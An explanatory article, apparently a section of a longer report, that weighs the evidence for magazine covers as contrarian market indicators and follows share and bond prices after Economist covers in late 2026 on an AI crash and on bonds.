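Baker seems right that delay makes the eventual losses bigger. Revenue might catch up in the meantime, but on recent figures it isn't doing so. Another year of building at the current pace adds about $1 trillion of hardware, which would need roughly $500 billion of extra yearly revenue to pay for itself. OpenAI and Anthropic together added about $95 billion over the past year. Other companies earn money from AI too, but probably not enough to close the gap.

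The Wall Street Journal replies that even a slow deflation of the AI boom could be very painful. Many of the people it surveyed believed that a large fall in AI investment could "cripple economic growth" even without a crash. That looks too strong if only data-center construction slows, because most of the equipment is imported. But today's share prices reflect an expectation that construction will continue. If the hyperscalers announced smaller budgets, Nvidia's expected profits would fall at once, and households would lose wealth long before the last data center was finished.

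## Do magazine covers predict markets in reverse?

Magazine covers may predict markets in reverse, but only weakly. Some investors took the AI crash cover as a contrarian indicator, meaning a sign that the market will do the opposite of what it suggests. In the two best-known studies, Economist covers with a clear market message were wrong about the market's direction over the following year about two thirds of the time. But gloomy covers are common and share prices usually rise, so some of those covers would have been wrong even if covers had no predictive value. The studies also used only a few dozen covers, and analysts chose most of them years later, when they could look up what had happened.

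### Where the idea comes from

The market forecaster Paul Macrae Montgomery devised the magazine cover indicator, and his version was narrower than the one investors use today. Bloomberg's *Misunderstanding the Magazine Cover Indicator* (2014) gives his three rules. The cover must be from a general magazine such as Time, not a business one. It must show a well-understood idea that is reaching its climax. Prices must already have risen a lot.

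Under those rules, a gloomy Economist cover is not a signal, because Bloomberg counts The Economist as a business publication and the third rule covers only market peaks. Later writers loosened both conditions. Elliott Wave International's *Why the Economist Cover Could Strike Again* agrees that general magazines work best but argues that financial ones sometimes give a signal too. Its example is The Economist's November 2009 cover, which showed Rio de Janeiro's statue of Christ taking off like a rocket. Brazil's economy grew fast for about another year, then slowed, and fell into a deep recession in 2015.

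The most famous case is BusinessWeek's "The Death of Equities", dated 13 August 1979. MacroBusiness (2016) reproduces the opening of a research note from Citi, the American bank, which places this cover at the stock market's low. That is a little misleading. Bloomberg quotes a Wall Street Journal writer's calculation that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, stood at 867 when the cover appeared and at 779 three years later, a fall of 10%, or 32% after inflation. Crossing Wall Street's *The Magazine Cover Indicator* points out that the great bull market began three years to the day after the cover, so someone who bought shares when it appeared would eventually have done very well.

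The Economist's "Drowning in oil", from March 1999, is a much better example of the indicator working. Oil cost about $10 a barrel, and the magazine thought it might fall to $5. But the price had reached its low and was about to recover.

Other popular examples come from Time, which made Jeff Bezos its Person of the Year in December 1999, three months before the dotcom bubble peaked. Its cover of 13 June 2005 read "Home $weet Home", and Elliott Wave International notes that shares in American homebuilders were peaking at about that time. Another example is The Economist's December 2016 cover on the mighty dollar, which *Mighty Dollar* (2017) says appeared as the dollar peaked.

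Some of the examples don't hold up. Bloomberg includes Mark Zuckerberg, Time's Person of the Year for 2010, and suggests that the award was bad for Facebook's shareholders. Facebook didn't sell shares to the public until 2012, and the price had roughly doubled by the time Bloomberg published this.

### Covers that proved right

Many magazine covers have pointed the right way, though investors rarely collect them. In February 2013 traders mocked a cheerful cover of Barron's, an American investment weekly, as a "kiss of death" for the Dow, which was then approaching its record of about 14,165. In response, The Reformed Broker's *Think Twice Before Fading Barron’s Covers* (2013) collected earlier bullish Barron's covers that would have cost a contrarian money. The Dow passed its record the following month, and in early December 2026 it was above 51,000. InvestmentNews' *Magazine cover has a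 bull on it* grants the indicator some merit but warns that anyone who sells whenever the Dow makes headlines could be hurt if other investors keep buying.

The Economist's warnings about technology shares in 1999 are harder to score. The trader Brent Donnelly, who has studied the indicator twice, discusses three magazine covers from that year in Advisor Perspectives' *The Magazine Cover Jinx* (2024). After all three had appeared, the Nasdaq doubled between September 1999 and March 2000. Anyone who bet on a fall with borrowed money would have gone bankrupt. But the index then lost almost 80% from its peak, which left it about 60% below its September 1999 level. The warnings would probably count as wrong on a one-year test, although a reader who sold and stayed out for three years would have benefited.

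Recent optimistic covers have also been poor reasons to sell. In March 2024 The Economist showed a bull floating upward on balloons and asked how high markets could go. The S&P 500 has since risen by more than 40%. In October 2024 the magazine called the American economy "the envy of the world", which Yardeni QuickTakes, a market newsletter, treated as a bad omen. Two years later American shares were about a third higher.

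Donnelly also took the 2024 cover as a signal, but had trouble deciding what to trade. The cover showed a banknote soaring like a rocket, so the obvious bet was against the dollar. Donnelly decided that the cover was about the economy and recorded a purchase of long-term government bonds, which would gain if growth disappointed. The dollar weakened over the following year, but the bonds had lost value by October 2026, when long-term interest rates reached their highest level in 24 years. The cover was therefore a good contrarian signal for trading the dollar but a bad one for trading bonds.

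### Why a cover might point the wrong way

The usual explanation is that a story reaches a general magazine's cover only after most investors have acted on it. Professionals are the first to notice a rising price. As it keeps rising, the financial press covers it and amateurs buy. The editors of a general magazine come last, because they need a subject that most of their readers will recognize. By then nearly everyone who was going to buy has bought, so a little bad news is enough to push the price down. In a panic, nearly everyone who might sell has sold by that point, so a little good news is enough to push the price up. HumbleDollar quotes the Citi analysts as saying that such a story "has been in vogue for some time and is likely past its peak".

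The idea that covers predict markets in reverse is plausible, but it assumes that people have already traded on a story by the time it reaches a cover. A cover is only evidence that they have heard it. A fund that has borrowed heavily may have to sell months after the bad news is widely known. The indicator is also famous, so if it worked reliably, traders would buy as soon as a gloomy cover appeared, and the profit would disappear.

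*Are Cover Stories Effective Contrarian Indicators?* (2007), by Arnold, Earl and North, three finance professors at the University of Richmond, lists six possibilities. If a cover contains real news, investors may react correctly at once, react too little or overreact. If it contains nothing new, the price may already be right, it may be wrong, or it may keep moving because the shares are popular. The cover would be a contrarian signal only if investors overreact or the price is wrong. It would be a reason to follow the trend if investors react too little or the shares' popularity keeps the price moving.

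Donnelly adds a second explanation, mean reversion, which is the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. An athlete who appears on the cover of Sports Illustrated has usually just had an exceptional season, partly through luck, so the next season tends to be worse, which fans call a jinx. Likewise, an asset's price has to move a very long way before the asset gets a cover.

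But a contrarian makes money only if prices reverse, and growth can return to normal without that happening. If shares gain 40% in one year and 10% in the next, their exceptional run has ended, but someone who bet on a fall after the first year has lost 10%. Similarly, an athlete whose results slip after a great season is usually still a good player.

### What the studies found

There are four main tests. Arnold and colleagues tested cover stories about single companies. Gregory Marks and Donnelly, then both at Citi, tested The Economist's covers in 2016, and Donnelly updated their study in 2024. Kuemmerle, the commodities newsletter writer who trades against covers, ran a larger test in November 2026.

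| Study | Covers | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues (2007) | 549 company stories in BusinessWeek, Fortune and Forbes, 1983–2002 | Returns for two years before and after, compared with the market and with similar companies | Extreme performance ended but didn't reliably reverse |
| Marks and Donnelly (2016) | 44 Economist covers, 1998–2016 | Price of the related asset a year later | 68% pointed the wrong way |
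| Donnelly (2024) | About 60 covers since 1997, 55 of them from The Economist and the rest from Time | Price after one, three and six months, one year and two years | About 65% pointed the wrong way after a year |
| Kuemmerle (2026) | 137 Economist covers, 2000–2026 | Simulated trades against each cover | Annual returns fell from 8.2% to 7.6% |

Arnold and colleagues have the largest sample and the most careful method. They graded each headline from very positive to very negative. Over the two years before publication, companies with positive covers had beaten the market by about 80 percentage points, and those with negative covers had trailed it by 23.

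Most of the difference disappeared afterwards. In the year after a negative cover, the company's shares rose by an average of 13.2%, compared with 9.6% for the market over the same periods. A contrarian who bought them would have beaten the market by only 3.6 points, too little to distinguish from luck. After positive covers, shares beat the market by 5.9 points. A few big winners probably account for much of that, because a test based on the typical company showed nothing unusual. Selling after a positive cover would still have lost money on average.

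Crossing Wall Street nevertheless presented these results as evidence of "a contrary indicator", and *Biz magazine covers as contrarian indicators* (Roush, 2007) relayed a similar interpretation. The professors drew a more modest conclusion. They advise anyone betting against a company featured on a very negative cover to take the profit and end the bet, but they find no good case for buying the company's shares.

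But their study doesn't rule out a contrarian effect, because it includes only about 100 negative covers and the margin of error around the 3.6 points runs from roughly minus 4 to plus 11. These figures come from a 2006 draft and may differ from the final ones, since the journal's editors later printed a correction to the published article, *Errata* (2007). Many believers would also say that the professors tested the wrong thing. Talking Biz News' *Magazine covers as investment tools* (2006) reports that Barry Ritholtz, a New York money manager, objected that the indicator suits broad trends, not single companies. He asked "Which cover was your sell signal?" about Steve Jobs of Apple, who had by then appeared on 56 major covers.

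Marks and Donnelly did look at broad trends, searching nearly 1,000 Economist covers for emotional or exaggerated treatments of a market theme. They kept 44. According to MoneyShow, a cover had to clearly refer to a market or asset and justify an obvious contrarian trade, among other conditions. The hit rate, or the share of contrarian signals followed by the predicted price move, was 68%, so about 30 of the covers had pointed the wrong way after a year. Buying after a bearish cover returned 18% over that year, and selling after a bullish one returned 7.5%.

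The Economist replied through Buttonwood, its financial markets column. MoneyWeek's *The Economist: a contrarian indicator?* reports that the column found the results "a little chastening" but objected that some warnings, such as those about the dotcom bubble, were right, though more than a year early. The column also questioned some of the analysts' matches between covers and assets, such as counting a cover against Scottish independence as a bearish view of British shares.

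Donnelly's update found 39 bearish covers and 23 bullish ones. Markets began to move against the covers almost at once, and the effect was strongest after about a year, when an investor who had followed the covers could expect to have lost roughly 10%. The contrarian signal was strongest for commodities and only slight for currencies. Kuemmerle describes commodity covers as Donnelly's weakest signal, but Donnelly reports the opposite. Donnelly admits that the indicator hadn't worked very well recently.

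Kuemmerle tested whether an investor could make money this way. His simplest strategy held the S&P 500 and added a bet against each cover for three to twelve months. The bets lowered the annual return from 8.2% to 7.6%, which over almost 27 years would turn $10,000 into about $72,000 instead of $83,000. The average cover trade did gain 2.7% over twelve months, mostly because betting against a bearish cover about the whole stock market means buying shares, which tend to rise.

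He then sorted the covers by type and added rules for when to enter and leave each trade. Trading on crisis covers about banks lost money all seven times, because the covers appeared in the middle of a sell-off instead of at its end. Betting against euphoric covers lost money too. The remaining strategy, buying after panicky covers about countries, interest rates and currencies once prices had begun to turn, earned 2.3% a year after costs when run alone.

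Kuemmerle invites institutions to invest in his strategy, so he has an interest in finding that some version of it works. That makes his unfavorable results, such as the finding that the simple version loses money, more believable than his favorable ones.

### How a useless cover gets a 65% hit rate

A hit rate means little without the base rate, which is how often the price move happens without any signal. Suppose, for illustration, that shares rise in 75% of years, and that 80% of covers are gloomy but covers carry no information, so prices behave the same way after gloomy and cheerful ones. A contrarian buys after every gloomy cover and bets on a fall after every cheerful one.

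Out of 100 covers, 80 are gloomy, and shares rise after 60 of them. The other 20 are cheerful, and shares fall after five. The contrarian is right 65 times and has learned nothing from the magazine. In general:

hit rate = g × u + (1 − g) × (1 − u)

Here g is the share of covers that are gloomy and u is the share of years in which the asset rises.

The result matches Donnelly's 65%, but partly by luck in the choice of inputs. Only 63% of Donnelly's covers were gloomy, and many were about currencies or commodities, which don't rise nearly as dependably as shares. The table shows how much the inputs matter. Its last column gives the approximate chance that 62 covers with no predictive value would produce at least 40 successes, about the number Donnelly found.

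| Gloomy covers | Years in which the asset rises | Hit rate of useless covers | Chance of 40 or more successes in 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 65% | 58% |
| 63% | 75% | 56% | 12% |
| 63% | 50% | 50% | 2% |

The right figure for Donnelly's mix of assets probably lies between the last two rows. Base rates therefore explain some of the 65% but not all of it, and the rest is suggestive but well short of proof.

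Donnelly has a good reply to the base-rate objection. Most of the assets in the study rose enormously after 1997, yet they fell on average after bullish covers, which a general upward drift can't explain. But there were only 23 such covers, and Donnelly didn't adjust for each asset's volatility, so one or two collapses in the price of oil could determine the average. Kuemmerle used more covers and found that betting against the euphoric ones wasn't profitable. The two results are hard to reconcile, and the case for selling on good news looks weak.

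The case for buying after a gloomy cover is better. Citi's 18% is about twice the S&P 500's average annual return since 2000, so the market's usual rise doesn't fully explain it. But gloomy covers tend to appear after prices have already fallen sharply, and prices sometimes rebound from such falls with or without a cover. To isolate the cover's effect, an analyst would have to compare these periods with equally bad ones that had no gloomy cover. Neither Donnelly nor Kuemmerle reports such a comparison.

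### Hindsight, small samples and 875 rules

Analysts who choose covers years later usually know what happened next, which can affect the result even if they choose in good faith. "Drowning in oil" comes to mind as a strong market call partly because it was so wrong, while a cover that was roughly right is easy to dismiss as ambiguous. The requirement that a cover justify an obvious contrarian trade makes the problem worse, because a trade that worked tends to look more obvious.

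Marks and Donnelly kept about one Economist cover in 22, while Kuemmerle kept one in ten. This difference casts doubt on Donnelly's view that other people applying the same criteria would end up with much the same list. Kuemmerle may have used a looser standard, but then the choice of standard matters a great deal, and the stricter list has the more impressive results.

The remedy is to write down each trade when the cover appears. Donnelly has done this since late 2021, through an imaginary fund called Magazine Cover Capital. He says the 65% rate also held for covers outside the original study. That is encouraging, but the 2024 sample has only about 18 more covers than the first. If 12 of those pointed the wrong way, chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about one time in eight.

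Small groups can also produce striking patterns by chance. If each call were a coin toss, all seven bank covers would be wrong only 1 time in 128. But someone who sorted covers into ten groups of seven would have about a 15% chance of finding at least one group that was all right or all wrong. Several of the bank covers probably came from the same crisis, which would make them closer to two or three separate tests than to seven.

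The most serious problem with Kuemmerle's profitable version is that he tried 875 combinations of rules. His strategy trades about 1.2 times a year, or roughly 32 times since 2000, so he tested about 27 combinations for every trade. If 875 unrelated strategies each made 30 trades, with an even chance of being right on every one, the typical strategy would get 15 right, but the best would have about a 90% chance of getting at least 23 right. Anyone who saw only that strategy would think its rules worked.

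Kuemmerle's combinations overlap heavily, so the distortion is smaller than in this example. He concedes that the exact settings make the result look better than it is and says the broad pattern is robust. He may be right, but confirming it requires covers beyond the original 137. At 1.2 trades a year, collecting even 15 new trades will take more than a decade.

### The bond cover of October 2026

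One new case is already under way. The Economist's cover of 10 October 2026, "Will bonds blow up?", came out when investors were demanding unusually high interest on American government debt. The yield on a bond is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price, and it rises when the price falls. A contrarian would therefore have bought bonds and hoped for lower yields. The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds, the usual benchmark, then moved as follows:

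- 7 October: The yield touches 5.368%, its highest since 2002, and settles near 5.29%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Treasury yields touch multi-year highs* (2026).
- 8 October: With the issue about to go on sale, the yield falls to 5.22%, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Pulls Back to 5.22% After a Relentless Climb* (2026) reports.
- 16 October: It is down to 5.09%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Treasury Yield Fell 22 Basis Points to 5.09%* (2026).
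- Early November: It reaches 4.84%, according to a headline in 24/7 Wall St.'s *2-Year Treasury Yield Drops 12 Basis Points to 4.46% After Jobs Data* (2026).
- 2 December: It is back at 5.08%, and traders expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates the following week, as Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) reports.
- 4 December: It slips to about 5.02% after weak employment figures, according to Mortgage News Daily's *Was it Data or Stocks?* (2026).

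So far the indicator has worked. Yields peaked within days of the cover, and the bond market hasn't crashed. Someone who bought a ten-year bond at a 5.22% yield would have made about 1.6% on the price by 4 December, plus about 0.8% in interest. Kuemmerle, who placed this bet, reported in mid-November a gain of one and a half times the amount he had risked.

The success is small so far, though. The price gain peaked at nearly 3%, and almost half of it has since gone. The cover also asked a question, so it is debatable whether The Economist made a prediction that could prove wrong. On the one-year horizon that Marks and Donnelly used, the result will not be known until October 2027.

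The bond cover and the AI cover are also not independent tests. When share prices tumble, investors often move money into government bonds, and part of the fall in yields came during the rout in AI shares in election week. In early December, Mortgage News Daily doubted that bonds would have gained as much if technology shares hadn't been falling. If AI shares recover strongly, bond prices could well fall, and a contrarian who had bought both would then lose on the bonds part of what they gained on the shares.

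## How did investors react, and what did prices do next?

Some investors called the cover a buy signal, but it is hard to find a named investor who acted on it. The Nasdaq fell 10% in the following week, its worst week since March 2020, then recovered much of the loss before falling again on 4 December. Someone who bought the index at the close on Friday 13 November had probably lost a few percent by 4 December. Analysts usually judge these signals over twelve months, so three weeks of prices show very little about whether those investors were wrong.

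### Who called it a buy signal

The clearest report comes from Taiwan's 三立新聞網, which wrote on 17 November that investors, who saw the cover as a sign that AI shares were about to hit bottom, were getting ready to buy. Unnamed experts gave the usual explanation that a magazine takes time to produce, so the market has already reacted by the time an issue goes on sale.

The summary at the top of the article names no investors. A shorter headline elsewhere on the site attributes the excitement to internet users, so the reporter may have been describing social media posts more than purchases. Some of those posts were probably jokes. If many large investors did buy because of the cover, their purchases didn't stop the S&P 500 from falling every day of the following week.

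Other Taiwanese outlets reacted differently. 臺灣郵報 took the cover as a serious warning for the island's exporters. 商傳媒's *美股修正恐慌蔓延* (2026) argued on 19 November that extreme pessimism often comes shortly before a market recovers, but it relied on evidence other than the cover, some of it from The Economist's own archive. Researchers at Cambridge and London Business School had used AI to search nearly 800,000 of the magazine's articles, published over 170 years, for language about speculation, valuations and risk. Their measure put the probability of a bubble at 97%, about as high as just before the 2008 crisis, but a crash had followed similar readings only 6% of the time.

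The 6% figure could still be higher than the usual risk of a crash. If crashes follow 3% of ordinary periods, for example, a reading like this one would double the risk. The result also gives no reason to expect a rally, since prices can stay flat or fall slowly without crashing.

Some people disagreed with the leader by making ordinary arguments for owning shares, without treating the cover as a signal. On the issue's cover date, *Hat die Economist-Analyse den wahren Wert von KI-Aktien dramatisch unterschätzt?* (2026) relayed an article from Seeking Alpha, a site where investors publish their own research, which argued that The Economist might have badly underestimated the returns AI could bring. After the month ended, Yardeni (2026) wrote in *Tug-of-War* that economic fundamentals had not justified the extent of November's "AI Panic Attack".

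In January, Owen Lamont of the investment firm Acadian said that AI was not yet a bubble. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*, reports that by 18 November Lamont put the chance of a bubble at 70%, partly because well-informed investors were getting out of shares.

### Why Kuemmerle didn't buy

The most useful dissent came from Kuemmerle, who decided on 16 November that this cover did not qualify.

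In the simplest version of Kuemmerle's test, a new cover replaces any earlier one on the same theme. The November cover would therefore have ended a bet against AI shares that began with the flattering Huang cover in September, and started a bet in their favor. But Kuemmerle uses a stricter version, and the cover failed it in two ways.

It concerned a single sector, like the bank covers that had lost money every time in his study.

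Chip shares also hadn't reached a 52-week extreme, which in a sell-off means their lowest level in a year. They had fallen nearly 40% from their peak, but only after rising enormously. An index that climbs from 100 to 200 and then loses 40% still stands at 120. By this measure, panic wasn't as far advanced as Kuemmerle wants it to be before he buys.

The next week's prices made his caution look right, but they don't show that the rules work, since most reasons for staying out of the market would have looked good that week.

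### The worst week since March 2020

*The Age of Fragility* (Nixon, 2026) and *On the Money* (Baker, 2026) both report that the Nasdaq Composite, which covers nearly all shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 10% in the week ending 20 November. By then the Nasdaq-100, which covers the exchange's largest companies outside finance, was 20% below its high, which put it in a bear market. On the Friday, Tangermann reported that the S&P 500 had fallen for seven trading days in a row, its longest losing streak since 2020.

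Anthropic's shares began trading on Thursday 19 November, after the company sold them at $83 each. They briefly passed $111, but by Friday afternoon they had fallen 12% on the day to just above the offering price, nearly a quarter below their peak.

The fall could reflect investors' judgment of Anthropic, but the supply of shares may explain some of it. Nixon points out that the market had to absorb about one billion Anthropic shares that week. Another three billion were now eligible for sale, and seven billion more were due to go to staff in 2027 under share schemes. At $83, those ten billion shares would be worth $830 billion. Most holders won't sell at once, but buyers have good reason to hesitate when so many more shares could be sold.

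The listing may also have hurt other AI companies. Investors needed more than $80 billion to buy the new shares, and some probably raised the money by selling shares they already owned in the same sector.

Nixon lists several other causes:

- AI companies were raising so much money that they competed with governments for it, which pushed up the cost of borrowing.
- The political backlash had made investors doubt how fast companies could build data centers, and stricter safety rules might reduce AI revenue.
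- After the Huang scandal, Nvidia might finance fewer of its customers' data centers.
- Expensive oil threatened to raise inflation and interest rates, especially if Trump attacked Iran again.

Nixon also describes how the sell-off could reinforce itself. Mallika Sachdeva of Deutsche Bank found that Asian countries were putting much of what they earned from chip exports into American shares. Foreigners had bought $1 trillion of those shares over the past year. If AI companies ordered fewer chips, Asian exporters would earn less, and some of the demand for American shares would disappear. The November falls don't show that this had started.

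### The Economist's follow-up

The Economist's *How much more air can come out of the AI trade?* (2026) appeared on Sunday 22 November, two days after the bad week ended. Its subheading was "Markets are troubled—for good reason".

The Economist was clearly not retreating. It had predicted a crash on its cover, and in the new headline it took for granted that the AI trade was deflating and asked how far it would go. The new wording is slightly more cautious, because "air" can come out slowly and the answer could be "not much more". The article is also a weaker guide to the magazine's official position, because it ran in the finance section and was not a leader.

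The follow-up article in the finance section was timed worse than the cover. Nvidia reinstated Huang the next day, and AI shares recovered strongly in the last week of November. A contrarian who ignored the cover and bought on the follow-up would probably have done better than one who bought on the cover, at least until early December. But well-timed signals are easy to find in hindsight, and nobody had a rule for trading on finance-section articles.

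### The recovery, and 4 December

By the end of November, the losses looked much smaller. Yardeni puts the Nasdaq's decline for the month at 3.8% and the S&P 500's at 3.1%. On 23 November, Baker had written in *The AI Bubble* that AI shares could partly recover, though he still thought they were too expensive.

AI shares rose again in early December, then fell sharply on Friday the 4th. The Nasdaq Composite lost 2.37% and closed at 24,186.78, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Nvidia fell 7.81%. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) reports that Nvidia's rivals AMD and Broadcom fell 8.02% and 7.82%, and that Micron lost 4.47%.

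Two news reports caused most of the fall in prices. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stalled at about $50 billion, and Semafor reported that Nvidia was likely to miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly report with regulators. Senators had also questioned Huang the day before about chips that may have ended up in China.

AMD and Broadcom fell just as far as Nvidia, though only Nvidia had a late report, so investors were probably reacting mostly to something that affected all three companies. Weaker demand from OpenAI is the obvious candidate, and the hearing may also have raised the odds of stricter export controls.

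Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports that the day's losses wiped out the market's gains for the week. The Nasdaq-100 kept a 0.6% gain, according to APA's *US-Börsen mit deutlichen Abschlägen vor dem Wochenende* (2026). A trader told the Austrian agency that investors still lacked the conviction for a lasting turnaround and that the rebound looked increasingly tactical. Part of the rebound came from investors who had bet on falling prices and were buying shares back to close those bets. Such buying can lift a market quickly, but it stops once the bets are closed.

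### What a buyer would have made

The fairest date to measure prices from is the close on Friday 13 November, because people were already responding to the editorial by Saturday. Three weeks later, the position of someone who bought at that close was roughly as follows.

| Bought on 13 November | Position on 4 December | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | Probably a small loss, at most about 6% | Index levels and weekly changes |
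| Nvidia | Probably a loss | The shares had to gain 8.5% by 3 December to break even |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | Uncertain, probably a loss | Its largest members fell about 8% on 4 December |
| Oracle | A loss | The shares hit their lowest level in more than three years |

The 6% limit for the Nasdaq is based on the index's level at the end of 2025, about 23,242. Tangermann reported that the index had lost all its gains for the year by the afternoon of 20 November, so it was then no higher than that level. If it had fallen 10% in a week, it closed on 13 November at no more than about 25,800. Its close of 24,187 on 4 December was 6% below that figure.

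Based on the monthly figures, the buyer appears to have lost less, or even gained. The Nasdaq fell 4.8% in election week but only 3.8% in the whole of November, so it ended the month about 1% above its close on 6 November. The buyer's result depends on how the index moved in the week between that close and the purchase, when Huang resigned. At the end of November, the buyer was up about 1% if the index was flat that week, or down about 2% if it rose 3%.

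Together, these figures imply that the Nasdaq rebounded by 9% to 12% in the five trading days after 20 November, which would be extraordinary, so one of them may be loosely rounded or refer to a different Nasdaq index. A loss of a few percent fits the evidence best.

Nvidia's result is less certain because news reports gave its moves in percentages, not prices. The shares fell 7.81% in one day, so a buyer from 13 November would be ahead only if they had first risen at least 8.5%. If commentators' figures for the week of 16 November are right, the shares may have fallen about a tenth that Monday, and would then have needed to rebound about 20% by 3 December. Huang's return could have caused a large jump, but probably not one that large.

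Waiting to buy might have helped. A reader who learned of the signal from 三立新聞網 on the Tuesday and bought that day would have avoided the early part of the week's fall, and waiting until the following Monday would have avoided all of it.

### Why three weeks can't settle it

Citi's analysts found an average gain of 18% over the year after gloomy covers, which is about 1% every three weeks if spread evenly. Shares move much more than that for unrelated reasons. If the Nasdaq typically moves 30% at random over a year, it moves about 7% over three weeks, because random movements grow with the square root of time.

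On those assumptions, a buyer following a cover signal as good as Citi's would still have a loss after three weeks about 44% of the time. With a worthless signal, the buyer would have a loss about 47% of the time, if shares otherwise tend to rise by 9% a year. The buyer's early loss is therefore almost equally likely either way. It counts very slightly against the signal, since Donnelly's update found that markets tended to turn against a cover almost at once.

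The Nasdaq's level in November 2027 will be only weak evidence of whether the contrarian signal works. On the same figures, the index would be higher after a year 73% of the time if the signal works and 62% of the time if it doesn't. A rise would therefore support the signal only slightly, and even a dramatic move after a single cover couldn't show much more.

Buyers can also be early and still do well. 商傳媒 recalls that Warren Buffett urged Americans to buy shares in October 2008, when the market had already fallen about 40%. The S&P 500 fell another 20% to 30% before bottoming in March 2009, but people who bought in October and held on made a lot of money. The case is famous partly because it worked. People who bought technology shares in the autumn of 2000, also after a large fall, waited much longer to recover their losses.

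### What the falls show about the leader's argument

A fall in prices after the cover doesn't show that The Economist's reasons were right either. Its main concern was that AI wouldn't earn enough to justify the spending, but shares can also fall because oil is expensive, because Anthropic is selling $81 billion of stock or because Nvidia's chief executive has resigned. The recovery doesn't show that the reasons were wrong, because AI companies' prospects of earning several trillion dollars a year can't have changed much in the week that Huang got his job back.

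Baker's explanation for the worst week is closer to the leader's. He reports that many people in the industry blamed slowing revenue growth, but he thinks the problem goes deeper, because most customers don't need the expensive models and the cheap ones can't support trillion-dollar companies. His view seems too strong, since large businesses are paying Anthropic a great deal. But revenue growth did slow, and companies had disclosed much of the slowdown before the cover appeared.

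The best evidence so far for the leader's argument came on 4 December, with the news that OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20% below its own target for the quarter. Shortfalls of this kind would leave data centers unable to earn back their cost. The revenue figure would matter just as much if the Nasdaq had risen that day. However, it covers only one company over two months, while The Economist estimated what the whole industry must earn by around 2030.
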